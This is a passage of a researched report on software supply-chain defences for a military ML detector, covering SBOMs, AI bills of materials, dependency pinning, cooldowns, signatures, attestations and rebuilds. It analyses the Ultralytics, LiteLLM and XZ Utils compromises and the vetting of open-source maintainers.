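The same vulnerability can also appear under different numbers. OSV's record for Pillow lists the libwebp flaw as CVE-2023-5129 and mentions CVE-2023-4863 as its previous number, while the OpenCV record uses only the older number. An administrator who searched for one number might not find both packages.

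The databases add warnings at different speeds. GitLab's *GHSA-qr4w-53vh-m672* (2024) contains the same OpenCV warning under an identifier from GitHub's advisory database, but is dated 30 August 2024, eleven months after OSV's record. A scanner that relied only on GitHub's advisories could have passed the detector throughout those eleven months. Benedetti and colleagues mention a long delay in 2024 at the NVD, the US government's database, which affected many tools that depend on it.

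Some flaws have no CVE number. SGLang's had none when Oligo published its findings. A contractor could list SGLang correctly in its software bill of materials and still get no warning from a scanner that looked only for CVE numbers.

An SBOM would also fail to show that SGLang's faulty code came from vLLM, because copying a file does not create a dependency that a generator could list. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the dependencies that scanners assume and those in the actual software. The paper's prototype partly addresses this by analysing compiled code and adding missing relationships to an existing SBOM. This helps when a program calls a component but the SBOM doesn't record the link, though tracing altered copies is harder.

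Other components arrive only when the program runs. Developers often request a machine-learning model by writing its name in the code, and the program downloads the file when first needed. Nguyen and colleagues found the names of models flagged as unsafe in more than 21,000 places in public code. A generator that reads only dependency files would miss all of these references.

If the detector fetched its YOLO model this way, an SBOM of the container image would not include the model. An air-gapped command post could not download it, so the contractor would more likely pack the model into the image. An SBOM generator that looked for packages could still miss it, because a model is a file of numbers rather than a package.

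### Bills of materials for models and datasets

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds details about a model that an ordinary SBOM lacks, such as its origin, the older model its developers adapted, the training data, the licence and the known limitations. CycloneDX and SPDX have begun to include fields for these details. The detector's AIBOM might name the public YOLO model the contractor started from and the military image collection the contractor used for retraining. If somebody later discovered a backdoor in that YOLO model, the armed force could search for every product derived from it.

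Public models rarely come with enough information for a complete AI bill of materials (AIBOM). In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used OWASP's generator to produce AIBOMs for 97,940 models, nearly all those on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. The generator scores each AIBOM's completeness out of 100. The average was 54, and no model scored more than 69.

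The individual fields are more informative than the score. Every AIBOM had the model's name and version, and 73% gave a licence. Only 39% named a dataset, 17% described technical limitations and 10% discussed safety risks. A buyer who checked only that the description field was filled would have accepted nearly every AIBOM, but all except 211 of the descriptions were placeholder text.

Some information may be missing because the generator failed to extract it. The fields for intended use and training details were empty in all 97,940 cases. Model publishers often describe intended use, so the generator probably missed at least some of those descriptions. The study therefore measures what one automatic tool can produce from a model's public page, which may be less than a careful reader would find there.

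Most of the models generate text and have little in common with the detector. Image classifiers, which label whole pictures, are closer to it, and their publishers named a dataset more often (914 of 1,082). But a buyer can't tell from a dataset's name whether someone has tampered with the pictures.

A defence contractor has an advantage over these publishers' users because it knows how it retrained the model and can record the details at the time. Erfan and colleagues describe tools that produce an AIBOM during training and include hashes of the data. The contractor would still depend on the publisher for the history of the original YOLO model. Some details of the military images might also be secret, so the staff who run the detector might receive only part of the AIBOM.

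### Before and after a compromise

Even a complete and accurate SBOM can fail to reveal malicious code. If the contractor had built the detector on 4 December 2024, a flawless SBOM would have correctly listed "pkg:pypi/ultralytics@8.3.41". The entry would have looked ordinary because nobody had yet reported that version 8.3.41 contained a cryptocurrency miner. A hash would have confirmed only that the contractor's file matched the malicious file everyone else had.

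An SBOM identifies components but does not test what they do, and better SBOM generators cannot change that. Just Security points out that the XZ Utils backdoor was in a legitimate component that would have appeared normal in an SBOM. An attacker who controls the build pipeline might also alter the SBOM. The buyer could make a second SBOM from the finished image and compare the two. This might reveal an extra package, but not a change inside an expected one.

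The same entry becomes useful once somebody reports the compromise. An armed force with stored SBOMs could search for Ultralytics 8.3.41 and learn within minutes which products contained it. Without stored SBOMs, staff would have to open each container image or ask each supplier, and some suppliers would have to ask their own suppliers.

Searching by name and version is also more robust than looking for traces of the malware. After the attack on Microsoft's Agent Framework, searching SBOMs for the two version numbers would have found both malicious versions even though their file names differed.

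A reliable software bill of materials could also show which systems do not contain an affected component, so that staff could keep those systems running instead of taking everything offline, as Belgium's defence ministry did after the Log4j breach. Omissions are dangerous here because an unlisted copy of the library would make a vulnerable system look safe.

The armed force has to keep the software bill of materials (SBOM) for every build, including those it has replaced, because a command post may still be running an image from months ago. Also, if the contractor built one image with a malicious package and the next with a clean version, the newest SBOM would show nothing wrong, even though the malware might already have stolen the contractor's credentials. Investigators would need the older SBOM to learn that those credentials had to be replaced.

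The archive should also cover build tools. An SBOM of the detector's image would not have listed the malicious version of Trivy, which ran only in build pipelines. Larson notes that an SBOM can also record the tools and environment used to build a package. A contractor with such records could have quickly checked whether it had run the malicious scanner, and on which days.

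## What does pinning dependencies guarantee?

Developers pin a dependency by specifying the exact version that the installer may use. Pinning would have kept several of the malicious releases described above out of a contractor's build, but the protection depends on how much the developers pin.

### From a version range to a lock file

Suppose the contractor rebuilt the detector on 4 December 2024, shortly after the malicious Ultralytics 8.3.41 appeared on PyPI. The table shows four ways the contractor could have asked for the package (the hash is invented and shortened).

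| Practice | Example | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version range | `ultralytics>=8.3` | Versions before 8.3 | Every later release, including 8.3.41 |
| Exact version | `ultralytics==8.3.40` | Other versions of Ultralytics | A different file with the same version number, and new releases of the packages Ultralytics needs |
| Exact version with a hash | `ultralytics==8.3.40 --hash=sha256:9c1e…` | Any other file offered as Ultralytics | Whether the chosen file is safe |
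| Full lock file | A version and hash for every direct and transitive dependency | Any file that isn't on the list | Whether the listed files are safe |

With the range, a fresh installation would have fetched 8.3.41, because pip normally picks the newest version that fits. Pinning the exact version would have kept 8.3.41 out. But pip would still have chosen the versions of the packages Ultralytics needs, so a malicious release of requests or urllib3 could have entered the same build.

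Pinning a version number doesn't guarantee which file is installed. Many releases include several files for different operating systems and processors, and a second package index can offer a different file under the same name and version number. If the pin includes a hash, the installer computes the hash of the downloaded file and rejects the file if the two don't match. In 2022, pinning the hash of PyTorch's own torchtriton would have made pip reject the attacker's package, whatever its version number.

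If one requirement has a hash, pip stops with an error unless every other package in the installation also has an exact version and a hash. For a large dependency tree, most people would use a tool that writes a lock file rather than compile this list by hand. PyPI lists uv, Pipenv and pip-compile as examples, though pip-compile must be run with its option for generating hashes.

The command "pip freeze" lists every package on a machine with its exact version, including transitive dependencies. PyPI's staff say that this list is not a lock file because it contains no hashes. Without hashes, anyone who installs from the list later will get whatever file the index then offers under each name and version. Pip's developers are working on a separate command, "pip lock", which writes a lock file in a standard format.

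### How many LiteLLM installs were unpinned?

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 gave PyPI's staff an opportunity to estimate how many installations accept the newest version of a package. The malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and installers downloaded them about 119,000 times. In a normal week, LiteLLM has 15 to 20 million installs. The calculation goes as follows:

- A week has 10,080 minutes, so the normal rate is between 1,488 and 1,984 installs a minute. PyPI uses a figure of about 1,700.
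- The attack lasted 152 minutes, so installers downloaded the malicious versions about 783 times a minute.
- Dividing 783 by 1,984 gives 39%, and dividing it by 1,488 gives 53%.

PyPI rounds this to 40–50% and concludes that this share of installs was unpinned. The estimate is rough because it compares a Tuesday with an average that includes nights and weekends. The normal rate at that hour may have been higher, which would make the unpinned share lower. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46,996 downloads in only 46 minutes, which would raise the share to between 51% and 69%. PyPI's timing is the better evidence because its own staff blocked the package.

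The number of downloads also differs from the number of infected machines. According to a post in the forum thread *liteLLM compromised?*, many mirrors (servers that keep copies of PyPI) download every package automatically. A build pipeline may fetch the same release several times a day, and the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded the LiteLLM proxy. FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 pip downloads of version 1.82.8 as an environment where the malware ran, which is probably too many. But the number of downloads can also understate the damage, because a contractor can download the package once, build it into a container image, and copy that image to hundreds of machines.

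FutureSearch also examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that name LiteLLM as a direct dependency and found that 88% accepted the malicious versions. Most of these set only a minimum version. Another 383 had an upper limit too high to exclude the malicious versions, such as "below 2.0". Only 209 of the 2,337 required one exact, safe version.

A lock file made before the attack protected an application regardless of these ranges, as long as nobody regenerated it while the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM reported that customers who ran its official container image were unaffected, because that image pins its dependencies and didn't use the compromised packages from PyPI.

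### A matching hash does not make a file safe

The hashes in Python lock files usually come from SHA-256, a calculation that turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hash matches, the contractor can be confident that it has the same file the lock file's creator had, but it can't tell from the match what that file does.

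If an engineer had created a lock file for a staff tool at 11:00 UTC on 24 March 2026, 21 minutes after the first malicious LiteLLM version appeared, the file would have recorded the hash of the malware. Each later build would have compared the hashes, found a match and installed the malware again. After PyPI removed the release, the build would have failed unless the contractor kept its own copy of PyPI's packages, in which case the lock file would have kept the malware in use.

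Somebody has to examine a file to show that it is safe. When LiteLLM's maintainers checked their 20 earlier releases after the March attack, they searched each file for known traces of the malware and compared its contents with the source code on GitHub. They judged the releases clean based on those checks, then published the files' hashes, which let users confirm that they had the same files the maintainers had checked.

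LiteLLM's users faced the same problem again in October. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) acknowledge in *What we are changing after October 21* that the project's own release pipeline built and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attacker got in with a key that the company had accidentally exposed in May and never revoked. An engineer who updated a lock file during the two hours when the malicious version was on PyPI could have recorded a valid hash for it.

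### Old pins keep old flaws

Pinned software also keeps its accidental flaws until somebody changes the pin. In March 2026, LiteLLM's maintainers told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or wait for a later verified release. They later disclosed a flaw in how the proxy checks users' access keys, which let an attacker insert commands into a database query. They list versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected, a range that includes both 1.82.6 and the first clean release after the attack, 1.83.0. Users who pinned 1.82.6 in March and never changed it avoided the malware but were still running a vulnerable proxy.

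The detector could have the same problem. If the contractor had pinned PyTorch 2.5.1 and never updated it, the product would still contain both flaws in restricted model loading that became public in 2025 and 2026. A scanner would report the flaws, but removing them would require a new image.

Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies, can do part of this work by checking for new releases and proposing changes that developers can accept or reject. Earlier research cited in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that projects with automated proposals updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without notification tools. But their developers accepted only about a third of the proposals. They worried that updates would break their software and found it hard to judge what a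 change would affect.

### Is pinning futile?

Many developers pin only the packages they name themselves. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) tested how much protection this gives in npm, the main package system for JavaScript. They selected 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects from GitHub, and made a copy of each with every direct dependency pinned to an exact version. They then worked out the dependency trees of the originals and the copies at five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, keeping the requirements unchanged. To do this, they used an undocumented option in npm's installer that chooses packages as they stood on a past date.

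They then counted the "floating" dependencies in each tree, places where a version range would let in a new release automatically. Pinning reduced the average only from 432 to 428 because most of the packages were transitive. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, and other packages' maintainers had set the version requirements for those 150.

The benefit also shrank as the trees grew. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning changes the natural logarithm of the number of floating dependencies by about −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of packages in the tree. That is roughly 17% fewer floating dependencies for a tree of 50 packages and about 9% fewer for 150. The researchers calculated that the benefit disappears at 498 packages, a size that 26% of the GitHub projects reached. At 1,000 packages, pinning would increase floating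 dependencies by about 6%.

This increase comes from how npm resolves conflicts. If one package requires exactly version 1.2 of a library and another needs 1.3 or later, npm can install both. Each may bring its own floating dependencies, which gives an attacker more places to insert a malicious release.

Pip can install only one version of a package in an environment, so the same conflict would make the installation fail. In such systems, He and colleagues expect that pinning direct dependencies would still help slightly and not make things worse, but developers would spend more effort resolving conflicts. The figure of 498 packages therefore doesn't apply to the detector, but the main finding probably does, because Python packages also tend to accept ranges of versions. If the contractor pinned only OpenCV, PyTorch and Ultralytics, pip could still install new releases of most packages in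 the detector's dependency tree.

The study also measured the effect of leaving pins unchanged. On average across the five dates, the number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.1 to 2.7 per project, and the number of outdated direct dependencies rose from 6.0 to 8.8. Developers who updated their pins regularly would do better. The researchers counted opportunities for attack rather than real attacks, and assumed that every package was equally likely to be a target.

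The paper's title is broader than its advice. He and colleagues recommend that application developers use a lock file for the whole dependency tree, and 44% of the GitHub projects in the sample already did. The detector is an application, so its contractor can follow this advice. A library's developers can't protect their users in the same way, because pip ignores a library's lock file when someone installs the library. Even if Ultralytics' developers locked every package they used for testing, the contractor would still need its own lock file.

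In a second simulation, He and colleagues had the maintainers of a few central npm packages pin and review their dependencies on everyone's behalf. With 100 such packages, the average reach of an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential packages fell by 30%. If npm also let these maintainers pass their complete lock files on to users, it fell by 76%. These figures are optimistic because the simulation assumes that the maintainers recognise every malicious update and review each one without delay.

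### Waiting before an update

A contractor with a complete lock file still has to update it sometimes, and an update could bring in malware published that morning. A cooldown reduces this risk by making the installer ignore releases younger than a set number of days. In uv, the setting `exclude-newer = "P3D"` excludes anything published in the last three days, and pip has a similar option, `uploaded-prior-to`. PyPI's staff recommend setting a cooldown for the whole machine so it also covers install commands typed in a hurry.

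Woodruff (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, argued that waiting briefly before installing new releases would defeat most supply-chain attacks because people usually discover them within hours. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, later measured this for 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks, ten on npm and two on PyPI, between 2018 and 2026. In each attack, someone published the releases using a maintainer's stolen credentials. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them and a seven-day cooldown 40; the removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

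About half of the removal times are upper limits, so some releases may have disappeared sooner. But a larger dataset from the same study is less encouraging. Of 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages, 76% had a public warning within a day, 83% within a week and 90% within a month. Warnings often appear after the index has removed a release, so these percentages probably understate the share that a cooldown would have stopped. Both datasets contain only attacks that somebody eventually discovered.

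A one-day cooldown would have excluded the malicious releases of Ultralytics, Microsoft's Agent Framework and LiteLLM. According to Martin, installers downloaded LiteLLM's malicious October release about 49,000 times in two hours. The false torchtriton package was available for about five days, so a three-day cooldown would not have protected everyone. Its victims were installing PyTorch's nightly builds, and people who want the newest build are unlikely to use a cooldown at all.

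Recent versions of pnpm, another installer for JavaScript, have a one-day cooldown by default, but they install a release less than a day old if no older one satisfies the requirements. Santos-Grueiro recommends that users set the period themselves, which removes this exception.

Cooldowns are still uncommon in automated updates. Dependabot has offered them since July 2025, and Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used the service up to April 2026 had adopted them. Nearly all the adopters whose reasons were known wanted better security, and many acted after an automated checker warned them about their settings. Most adopters chose a seven-day delay. Without a delay, Dependabot can help spread malware because some projects accept its proposed updates automatically.

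### Exceptions for security fixes

A cooldown delays security fixes as well as malware. If PyTorch's developers fixed a serious flaw today, a contractor with a seven-day cooldown would not receive the new version for a week. Attackers could study the fix in the meantime, and Jensen and colleagues note that a public security patch can show them how a vulnerability works. LiteLLM now gives some users the most important fixes privately before publishing them. Datadog adds that cooldowns don't protect against accidental flaws in already published packages, because these can go unnoticed for far longer than any reasonable waiting period.

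PyPI therefore recommends combining a cooldown with a vulnerability scanner. Dependabot and Renovate, another update service, skip the cooldown for security updates by default. A developer using pip or uv can override the cooldown for a single package.

Attackers can exploit the exception for security fixes. He and his colleagues point out that attackers often disguise malicious releases as small fixes. Someone who has taken over a project can easily write "urgent security fix" in the release notes, so the contractor should make an exception only when an independent vulnerability database confirms the flaw. An engineer could then compare the new version with the old one, which is easier when the change is small.

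### Who finds the malware during the wait?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait to update depend on others to discover attacks. The March attack on LiteLLM supports this objection, because the crash at FutureSearch revealed the attack. If everyone had waited a week, that crash would have happened a week later, perhaps on thousands of machines at once.

But a malicious release can be discovered without a victim. Security companies scan new packages on PyPI and report suspicious ones through a special channel. In March 2026, reports from trusted researchers led PyPI to automatically block the malicious release of telnyx 3 hours and 42 minutes after its upload. Security companies would still scan new releases even if every ordinary user had a cooldown.

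Datadog, which makes a scanner, says that such tools recognise malicious packages only when they have rules for the signs a particular attacker leaves. An attacker could also write malware that does nothing for the first ten days. This wouldn't fool a researcher who read the code, but it would prevent the crashes and high processor use that have alerted users in the past. If cooldowns become common, attackers will have more reason to do this, and measurements from past attacks may then exaggerate how much cooldowns help.

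A defence contractor can usually wait a week before using a new library with little harm, because command software rarely needs one on the day it is released. The contractor has to wait before its pipeline downloads the package, because a delay between building the software and deploying it to the command post would not protect the contractor's credentials.

A cooldown is also weakest against a patient attacker who avoids attention, as a foreign intelligence service probably would. The XZ Utils backdoor was in public releases for about five weeks before anyone noticed it, so a seven-day cooldown would not have kept it out.

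## Do signatures, build records and knowledge of the maintainers show that code can be trusted?

Unlike lock files and cooldowns, signatures and build records can partly show who made a new release and which source code it came from. However, the attacker who compromised LiteLLM in October 2026 bypassed several signature and build-record checks at once.

### Signatures

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private one that the publisher keeps secret and a public one that it gives to everyone. To sign a file, a program computes the file's hash and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The contractor can check a new release this way, which it can't do with a hash from an old lock file.

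A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed this exact file, but not that the signer was the key's rightful owner or that the file is harmless. SolarWinds customers installed an altered update that carried the company's genuine signature.

With traditional signatures, users also have to find the right public key, and maintainers have to protect the private key for years. PyPI accepted signatures made with PGP, an older signing system, until 2023. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes managing keys and identities as a recurring difficulty of such signatures, which PyPI's replacement for PGP is designed to avoid.

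### Trusted Publishing

Trusted Publishing replaces a stored upload password with an identity check between the build pipeline and PyPI. On GitHub it works as follows:

1. The maintainer tells PyPI which repository and which workflow (a file of automated steps in that repository) may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that names the repository and the workflow.
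3. The workflow sends this token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token that expires after 15 minutes.

A successful upload therefore proves that the registered workflow sent the file. A stolen token that expires so soon is of little use, whereas a permanent one can be useful for years. In 2025, attackers altered workflows in many GitHub repositories to send stored PyPI tokens to outside servers. PyPI reports that the attackers obtained some tokens but apparently never used them on PyPI. A project that had moved to Trusted Publishing and cancelled its old tokens would have had no usable PyPI tokens for them to steal this way.

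According to PyPI (2025), more than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing by the end of 2025, and more than 20% of the year's file uploads came through it. Those projects make up roughly one in twelve of the packages that Mahon and colleagues counted on PyPI that year. The higher share of uploads suggests that projects which publish often adopted Trusted Publishing sooner.

### Attestations

The identity check happens between the pipeline and PyPI, so a user who downloads the package can't repeat it. An attestation gives the user a signed record to examine. Without one, the link between a package and its source is only a claim, because anyone who publishes a package can name any repository in its description. The proposal in *PEP 740* was meant to let users verify that a package comes from the repository it names.

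A package's build record is called provenance. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, it can include the repository and commit (the exact saved state of the code), the workflow, how the package was built, and the date the record entered a public log. Such a log makes it hard to remove or backdate an entry unnoticed.

The signing usually goes through Sigstore, a free public service. In this method, called keyless signing, the workflow creates a temporary pair of keys and sends Sigstore its identity token from GitHub. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that workflow. The workflow signs the package and then deletes the private key, so there is no stored key to steal.

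Maintainers get attestations without extra work if they publish from GitHub Actions, use Trusted Publishing and upload with the Python community's standard publishing tool (PyPI, 2024). When the feature was announced in November 2024, 20 of the 360 most popular packages had attestations, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. That share has probably risen, because many projects publish attestations by default. Neither this count nor the one for Trusted Publishing separates machine-learning packages from the rest, but Ultralytics and LiteLLM had both adopted Trusted Publishing before attackers misused their pipelines.

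A missing attestation is a warning sign only if the project's releases normally have one. Investigators recognised the later malicious Ultralytics releases as direct uploads because they lacked the project's usual attestations. Someone also has to check for attestations. PyPI displays them on its website and lets programs fetch them, so a contractor could refuse any update whose attestation was missing or named a different repository from the one in the previous release's attestation.

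An attestation comes from the pipeline that built the package, so it can be genuine even when that pipeline is compromised. The first malicious Ultralytics releases had valid attestations, which didn't show that the workflow had used a poisoned cache.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. An independent engineer can then rebuild a package and compare its hash with that of the official package. A match is strong evidence that the official pipeline added nothing to the source, and the engineer doesn't have to trust the pipeline's own records. In the Ultralytics case, a clean rebuild of version 8.3.41 would have differed from the package on PyPI.

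Many packages are not reproducible because their build tools record the time, a folder name, or the order in which the computer listed the files. Different compiler versions also produce different machine code. For a package written only in Python, a rebuild mostly means copying files into an archive, and the remaining differences are easy to examine. PyTorch is much harder to reproduce because it contains a large amount of compiled code for processors and graphics chips. An outsider would need the same compilers and Nvidia libraries, and a lot of computing time.

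A mismatch therefore doesn't prove sabotage. Even if the builds match, the software may still be unsafe, because the independent engineer will reproduce any malicious code that is in the source.

### How the LiteLLM pipeline came to publish malware

LiteLLM's maintainers rebuilt their release process after attackers used a stolen upload token in March 2026. According to LiteLLM, every step of the old pipeline shared one environment, which held permanent publishing credentials. The new pipeline separated testing and publishing into different repositories. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* also listed Trusted Publishing and signed container images among the changes. Build provenance was still only planned.

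On 21 October, the new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this to a configuration file that somebody added to one of the company's public repositories on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file from view and listed its keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

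The attacker used that key on 10 October. The agents needed access to GitHub to propose code changes, and the company had given them a token from the account that owned its GitHub organisation. This token gave the attacker full control of every repository. GitHub's usual second login step didn't stop the attacker, because the token had been issued after that step was completed and GitHub didn't require it again, even before sensitive changes.

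The attacker then ran workflows inside the company's repositories to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. Next, the attacker proposed a change to the repository that controls releases, to make it fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else. The attacker could not get the approval that the repository's rules required, so they used the owner's token to switch those rules off and put the change in directly.

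Normally, a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office also had to approve each release. The company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to get fixes out faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could probably have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

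LiteLLM's staff learned of the release about 80 minutes after publication. PyPI's copies were frozen by 13:23 UTC, but the container images stayed up for almost another hour while the staff woke colleagues who had access to the image registry. The general label "latest" also pointed to the malicious image, according to Park (2026) in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, so anyone who asked for the newest image in that period got the malicious one.

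The package contained two files that Python runs whenever it starts, including one like those in the March attack. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that one file stole credentials and the other installed a backdoor that contacted the attacker every hour for further code. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan et al., 2026) also reports credential theft and the loading of remote code.

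### Which checks would have caught it?

A user who checked the signature on the malicious image would have found nothing wrong, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed it. Trusted Publishing didn't stop the upload to PyPI either. PyPI checks which workflow a publishing request comes from, and this request came from the approved workflow, whose instructions had been altered.

An attestation would probably have passed as well. LiteLLM's release workflow is in a different repository from the source code, so the record would have listed the genuine release repository. It might also have given investigators the commit with the attacker's change. But a user who checked only the repository name would have accepted the package.

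LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and moved to keyless signing in November. Its *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to trust the old key only on images published before the malicious release, so they now need an image's date as well as a valid signature. The new signatures are tied to the workflow in the release repository, the repository that the attacker altered. They protect against theft of a stored key, but someone who again took control of that workflow could still produce a valid signature, as the guide implies when it says that verification "identifies who signed the image".

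A comparison with the public source code would have done better. Singh describes how the security company SafeDep compared every file in the release's source archive with LiteLLM's repository on GitHub. The official label for version 1.107.0 pointed to one commit, but the archive matched a commit made almost two hours later, plus five edited files. Four of these had a harmless extra line that also appeared in earlier, legitimate releases. The fifth was a file of build settings with one line that existed nowhere in the public repository:

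```toml
data = "cook"
```

This line told the build tool to copy a folder named "cook", which contained the malware, into the finished package. The attacker's source archive left the folder out, so someone who compared only the archive with GitHub would have seen a single strange line. The installable packages contained all three malicious files, which were easy to list.

The four harmless edits would have complicated an automatic check. A rule that rejected every difference between a release and its public source would have blocked LiteLLM's normal releases as well as version 1.107.0. The contractor would have had to record the expected differences and have an engineer examine any new one. That is manageable for a few important packages but much harder for a hundred transitive dependencies.

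An independent rebuild from the public source would also have exposed the attack, because the rebuilt package would have lacked three files that were in the published one. LiteLLM contains some compiled code, so even an innocent release might not have matched its rebuild byte for byte. A more careful attacker could have hidden the change in that compiled code, where the engineer might have mistaken it for an ordinary difference between compilers.

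The engineer would have had to fetch the source from LiteLLM's public repository rather than follow the release workflow's instructions, which led to the attacker's code. A rebuild from that code would have matched the malware. An attacker with the owner's token could also have put the malicious code straight into the public repository. A rebuild from there would have matched too, although other developers could have seen the change.

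The publicly known victims of the LiteLLM compromise were civilian users. If a defence contractor used LiteLLM in a staff tool, it could wait a week before accepting each new release, and its engineers could use that time to compare the package with the source or rebuild it.

### XZ Utils and the trusted insider

In October the attacker had to impersonate LiteLLM's engineers, but the XZ Utils attacker became a maintainer. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained this small compression tool largely alone for years. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful changes. The following year, other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share the work. These accounts had almost no history elsewhere, and many investigators suspect that they belonged to the same operation as Tan. Collin gradually gave Tan the right to accept changes and publish releases.

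Tan published the first version with a backdoor, 5.6.0, in February 2024. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it during a build was only in the release archive, which Linux distributions normally use. On some systems the resulting library interfered with SSH, the remote login tool, and let the holder of a secret key run commands without logging in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor at the end of March while investigating why logins were using so much processor time. By then it had reached mostly test editions of Linux, so a container image built on a stable edition would probably not have contained it.

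Tan had signed the releases with a key that the project recognised, so the signature was valid and belonged to the right person. Rebuilding from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but release archives of this type routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks, and people had learned to ignore them. If Tan had also put the script in the repository, the comparison would have found no difference, and someone would have had to read and understand the change to find the backdoor.

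Just Security argues that automated searches for insecure code would not have found the backdoor either, and says the attack "weaponized governance", meaning the arrangements that decide who may change a project. In many open-source projects these arrangements are informal. Project leaders typically act on "implicit trust and perceived reputation", according to *SocialCyber*, which describes a completed programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The programme explored ways to detect campaigns against open-source communities by analysing code together with developers' messages and social media. Such a tool might look for behaviour like the pressure on Collin, but it would also raise many false alarms, because impatient users complain to maintainers all the time.

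### Should it matter where maintainers live and work?

Some analysts want the Pentagon to examine the people and companies behind the open-source code it uses. Two cases from 2025 started much of this discussion. One involved easyjson, a library that programs written in the Go language use to read and write data. It is hosted on GitHub under an account belonging to MailRu, which is owned by VK, a Russian technology company whose chief executive the US Treasury sanctioned in 2022. The other involved fast-glob, a JavaScript library for finding files, whose only maintainer worked for the Russian internet company Yandex. Nobody reported malicious code in either library.

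Just Security argues for reviews. An honest, competent maintainer may live under a government that could force him to add a backdoor, and a company that owns a project's GitHub account can replace the people who run it. Neither risk appears in a vulnerability scan or a software bill of materials. The United States already restricts equipment from Huawei and ZTE because of who controls those companies, and Just Security says officials should apply the same reasoning to software.

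The proposed reviews would cover only the most critical systems. The government office that runs a programme would identify the essential components, and the contractor's security staff would help find out who maintains them, who controls their repositories, and whether a foreign government could influence those people. Reviewers would use company registers and sanctions lists, and could ask military counterintelligence for help with the most sensitive systems. Just Security says the aim is to make these dependencies visible without discouraging the use of open-source code.

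The comparison with Huawei has limits, because buyers of a telephone network depend on the manufacturer for sealed equipment and updates. With easyjson, anyone can read the code, keep a copy of a version they have examined, and stop accepting changes from VK. Foreign control is therefore less dangerous here, though the XZ Utils case showed that a skilled insider can hide malicious code in a public project.

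Nationality is also weak evidence that a package is unsafe. The attackers behind torchtriton, the Ultralytics releases and both LiteLLM compromises exploited an unclaimed name, a faulty workflow and stolen credentials. Knowing the maintainers' nationalities would not have helped anyone foresee any of these attacks. Russian developers maintain easyjson and fast-glob, which are widely used. That is a reason to ask what would happen if Moscow put pressure on them, but neither package is an example of such pressure.

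Reviewers would also raise many false alarms. Popular libraries have contributors all over the world, many of whom have emigrated or changed employers. If reviewers flagged every connection to an adversary's country in a large dependency tree, they would spend most of their time on harmless packages and have less time to examine code or check who can publish a release without a second person's approval.

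Spies can hide where they come from. GitHub doesn't ask contributors to prove their nationality, so whoever typed the name "Jia Tan" could have been from anywhere. Programmers can also change the time zone recorded with their code changes. A check based on names and profiles would therefore mostly catch people who are open about themselves, such as a Yandex employee who lists his real employer, and miss an intelligence officer with an invented identity. Legal ownership of an account, which was checked in the easyjson case, is harder to fake.

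Excluding people has drawbacks for the projects too. In October 2024 the leaders of the Linux kernel removed about a dozen maintainers with Russian connections from the project's official list, citing legal compliance. Some developers objected to the lack of explanation, and others feared that politics would decide who could contribute. Small libraries have fewer people to spare. Collin was vulnerable to Tan's offer of help because he was doing too much alone, and a rule that drove away honest volunteers would leave more maintainers in that position.

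Reviews would be more useful if they concentrated on who controls the project. A contractor could find out how many people can publish a release, whether anyone else has to approve it, and whether the list of publishers has changed recently. In early 2024, such a review of XZ Utils would have found very few maintainers, one of whom, Jia Tan, had recently gained permission to publish and had no verifiable identity. Those findings would have been a good reason to read Tan's changes closely, though they wouldn't have proved anything on their own. The same review of LiteLLM in October would have looked reassuring, because outsiders could see the approval rules but not the forgotten key that let an attacker switch them off.

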